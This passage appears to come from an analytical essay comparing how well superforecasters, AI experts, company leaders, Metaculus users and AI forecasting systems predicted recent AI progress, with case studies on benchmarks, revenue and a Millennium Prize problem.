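Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but there both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but the pattern suggests that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, whether or not it happens.

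Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

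The organizers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserve more trust, but participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they expected by 2100.

### Metaculus and the LEAP panel

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its own record on AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, its users' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

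The analysis was a reply to a critic who had calculated a score of 0.237 from some of the questions and called it near chance. Metaculus fairly points out that even if the users' probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, they would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. But 50% is a weak baseline. If 27% of the questions had resolved as yes, as on Polymarket, always predicting 27% would have scored 0.197, which is better than the users' median but worse than the weighted forecast.

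On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the users' median forecast had an average continuous ranked probability score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The weighted forecast was slightly worse this time, at 0.103. One of the analysts explained that users had been overconfident on the worst-scoring of these questions, and that moving their forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse.

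A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Few of its questions have resolved, but forecasters have done poorly on the early benchmark questions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately.

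The error is real but less significant than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, which made each one worth almost seven percentage points. The leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The problems also change over time, and the question resolves to the highest score on any set, so an unusually easy set can raise the result but an unusually hard one cannot lower it.

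### Researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd includes his own errors. As a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. Several months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest respondents had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, so a group of mostly junior newsletter readers beat a panel of experts. They were lucky, though, that two opposite errors canceled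 out, as described above.

Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies, but he thinks that figure may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

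Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Musk, Amodei and Altman account for three of the four misses on the AI Forecast Ledger, but the Ledger uses a different measure. If leaders expect a development in six months and it arrives in twelve, the Ledger counts this as a miss, even though their timing was off only by a factor of two. Todd himself predicted that AI would take about five years to score 97% on FrontierMath. It came within three points of that score in 13 months, so his timing was off by a factor of almost five.

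Still, the company leaders' record is harder to assess than the panel's. They choose when to speak, rarely give probabilities, and benefit when investors believe them. They also see models before the public does, so a good record over six months may reflect access more than judgment. Their boldest claims are about general ability, and a benchmark score is weak evidence about that. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that by 2026 or 2027 AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The deadline is still a year away, and people will probably disagree about whether he was right.

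### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Until 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year. He doesn't cite a specific question for this figure, so the question's exact wording and the number of forecasters are unclear.

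Other forecasts make the figure believable. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and gives his own estimate. Metaculus had two relevant questions, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) and *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the second of which had only 17 forecasters.

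| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a problem of this kind | 2054 (median year) |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves one or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus users | AI solves the next one to be solved | 38% |
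| June 2026 | Metaculus users | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030 |
| Summer 2026 | Human and AI forecasters, according to Alexander | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

The 5% was already more optimistic than LEAP's forecast. If LEAP's 10% is spread evenly over the months to the end of 2027, about 2% falls in the second half of 2026. The 5% was also close to the base rate. With one problem solved in 25 years, Laplace's rule gives about a 7% chance per year, or 4% in six months, of another solution by a human or an AI. LEAP panelists with low forecasts often used this argument. The argument has the same weakness as counting the years since 1958 to predict an AI song in the charts, because in almost all of those 25 years no AI was capable of attempting the problems.

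Panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within "a year or year and a half". He did not name the problem, but people later identified it as the one about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute said AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

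On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The head of DeepMind had given two estimates of when one of the Millennium Prize problems would be solved. The longer one pointed to July 2026, about two months before OpenAI, a rival company, announced its solution.

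A forecaster who had said 50% in the summer would have gained 3.3 bits over those who said 5%. That is a large gain from one question, but even well-calibrated forecasters should see about one in twenty of their 5% events happen. The Riemann proof also adds less evidence than an independent success would, because the same jump in mathematical ability probably made both solutions possible. The forecasters had already made the same kind of error on the olympiad, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which is stronger evidence against them.

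Some forecasters may have given low probabilities because of the resolution criteria rather than doubts about AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in print before it awards a prize, and several LEAP panelists concluded that the 2027 deadline was almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. The Metaculus question with 17 forecasters requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and an AI system "operating independently". Judges could disagree about whether 10,000 agents with human coordinators meet that condition. Forecasters who expected a solution but doubted that it would satisfy the criteria in time deserve more credit than they would get from their probabilities alone.

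The solution also counts against one of Cotra's ten claims for 2026. She was about 80% sure that AI would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. One wrong forecast at that confidence is consistent with good calibration.

### Skill or optimism

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so optimists about its pace have good records. Some of them may have understood AI better, while others may just have been optimistic at a time when progress was fast.

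Todd's account of his mistakes shows how many forecasts could depend on one judgment. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so someone who had bet on it would have beaten him on many questions by getting that one judgment right.

He also names a technical error that a skilled forecaster could have avoided. Todd had treated small early gains in benchmark scores as small progress, but these scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of a correct answer, and the next doubling takes the score only to 8%, but a few doublings later, another doubling adds more than 15 points.

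The AI Digest survey is the best evidence that optimism about AI progress was not enough to forecast well. Epoch AI divided the respondents by whether they expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 or later. The 2030 group tended to make higher benchmark forecasts but scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions, averaging −0.014 against +0.059 (higher is better). If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The gap was also tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2.

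The survey results don't show whether human-level AI is more likely to arrive in 2030, as the median respondent expected, or later. The median respondent was about right on benchmarks, which AI Futures Project notes would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030, but respondents who expected human-level AI later did equally well. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean for real work.

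The AI Futures staff who shared their results showed some evidence of skill. Compared with other respondents, they did best on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. Someone who predicted fast increases on every question would have done well only on Cybench.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that they got the pace "just right" overall. If so, the underestimates since 2022 may reflect an unusually fast period more than a permanent bias among experts.

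Forecasters have been revising their AI predictions, though perhaps too slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that successive surveys of researchers have consistently moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. Two revisions in the same direction can both be reasonable responses to surprising news, but forecasters who expect to revise in the same direction again next year should do so now.

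### Politics and real work

A good record on AI capabilities may not carry over to other subjects. Nardo (2026) argues this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, using Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then reason by writing notes to themselves, and then act as agents. He also correctly predicted that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. But he expected a much larger surge of AI propaganda than has occurred, and he expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks, which has not happened.

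Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. AI progress has been about three-quarters as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. It also predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo thinks this is because forecasters predicted capabilities by extending trends on a graph, and there is no such graph for how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate.

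The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one forecaster, Kokotajlo, whose correct and incorrect predictions are not equally precise. One of his correct predictions about 2026, "The age of the AI assistant", would be hard to get wrong. The AI Digest survey gives some independent support, because its respondents forecast benchmarks fairly well but expected public concern to reach more than three times its actual level. The State of AI Report's record is slight evidence against the explanation, since its policy predictions did about as well as its research predictions.

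If Nardo is right, different people may be best at forecasting different questions about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament on world politics. Their poor record on benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to ignore their forecasts about AI treaties and elections.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) raises a different doubt, that forecasters may be predicting benchmarks well but real ability badly. It examines the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Naam compares the horizon implied by benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. For September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133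 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The size of the gap depends on how Naam calculated it. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks, not measured directly. Todd thinks METR's own figure is on track to reach about six hours by the end of 2026. Using six hours would reduce the ratios to about 30 and 40, still a very large gap.

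One objection that Naam answers is that some tasks are impossible, which matters a great deal at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks that employees give an AI system are impossible because the instructions are wrong or the data is missing, the system would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, so some of the gap may reflect the messiness of office work. But an AI system that is supposed to replace researchers would have to deal with that messiness too.

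Naam's argument makes good benchmark forecasts a weaker reason for confidence about when AI will automate research. It does not change the grades of the forecasts themselves. The AI Digest respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, however useful that score is in practice. Revenue in 2025 was almost twice what the same respondents expected, which is a counterexample to any simple claim that forecasters overrate AI's usefulness.

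### AI systems as forecasters of AI

On general questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In Metaculus's comparisons, the professional forecasters' lead over a team of the ten best AI systems was down to 1.25 points per question in spring 2026 and almost disappeared in the summer. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system in the summer, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The gap also depends on which AI systems are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

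Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about 50 questions. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that an AI system had come third in the spring and that Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that one would win in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

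Questions about AI itself may be an exception. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly" and says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. The evidence about AI forecasters is still thin, because they have been this good at forecasting for less than a year and his main example is the missed 5% forecast. But there are reasons to expect them to underestimate AI progress. The most successful systems rely heavily on base rates, which mislead when a technology changes quickly, and they learned about AI from text that mostly describes older, weaker models.

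One way to correct forecasting systems that expect too little AI progress is to multiply their odds on AI advances by a fixed factor, as for a crowd with the same bias. A system trained on the events of 2026 may no longer need this correction.

The remedy suits questions about capabilities better than questions about politics. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China are to sign a treaty that slows AI development and verifies data center activity. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He was reluctant to accept these forecasts, partly because AI experts had outperformed superforecasters on the course of AI, and he admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his views. The experts' advantage in the 2022 tournament was on questions about benchmarks and the olympiad, which is little evidence that they would be better at forecasting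 diplomacy. A treaty between two governments is much closer to the questions on which superforecasters and AI systems have built their track records.
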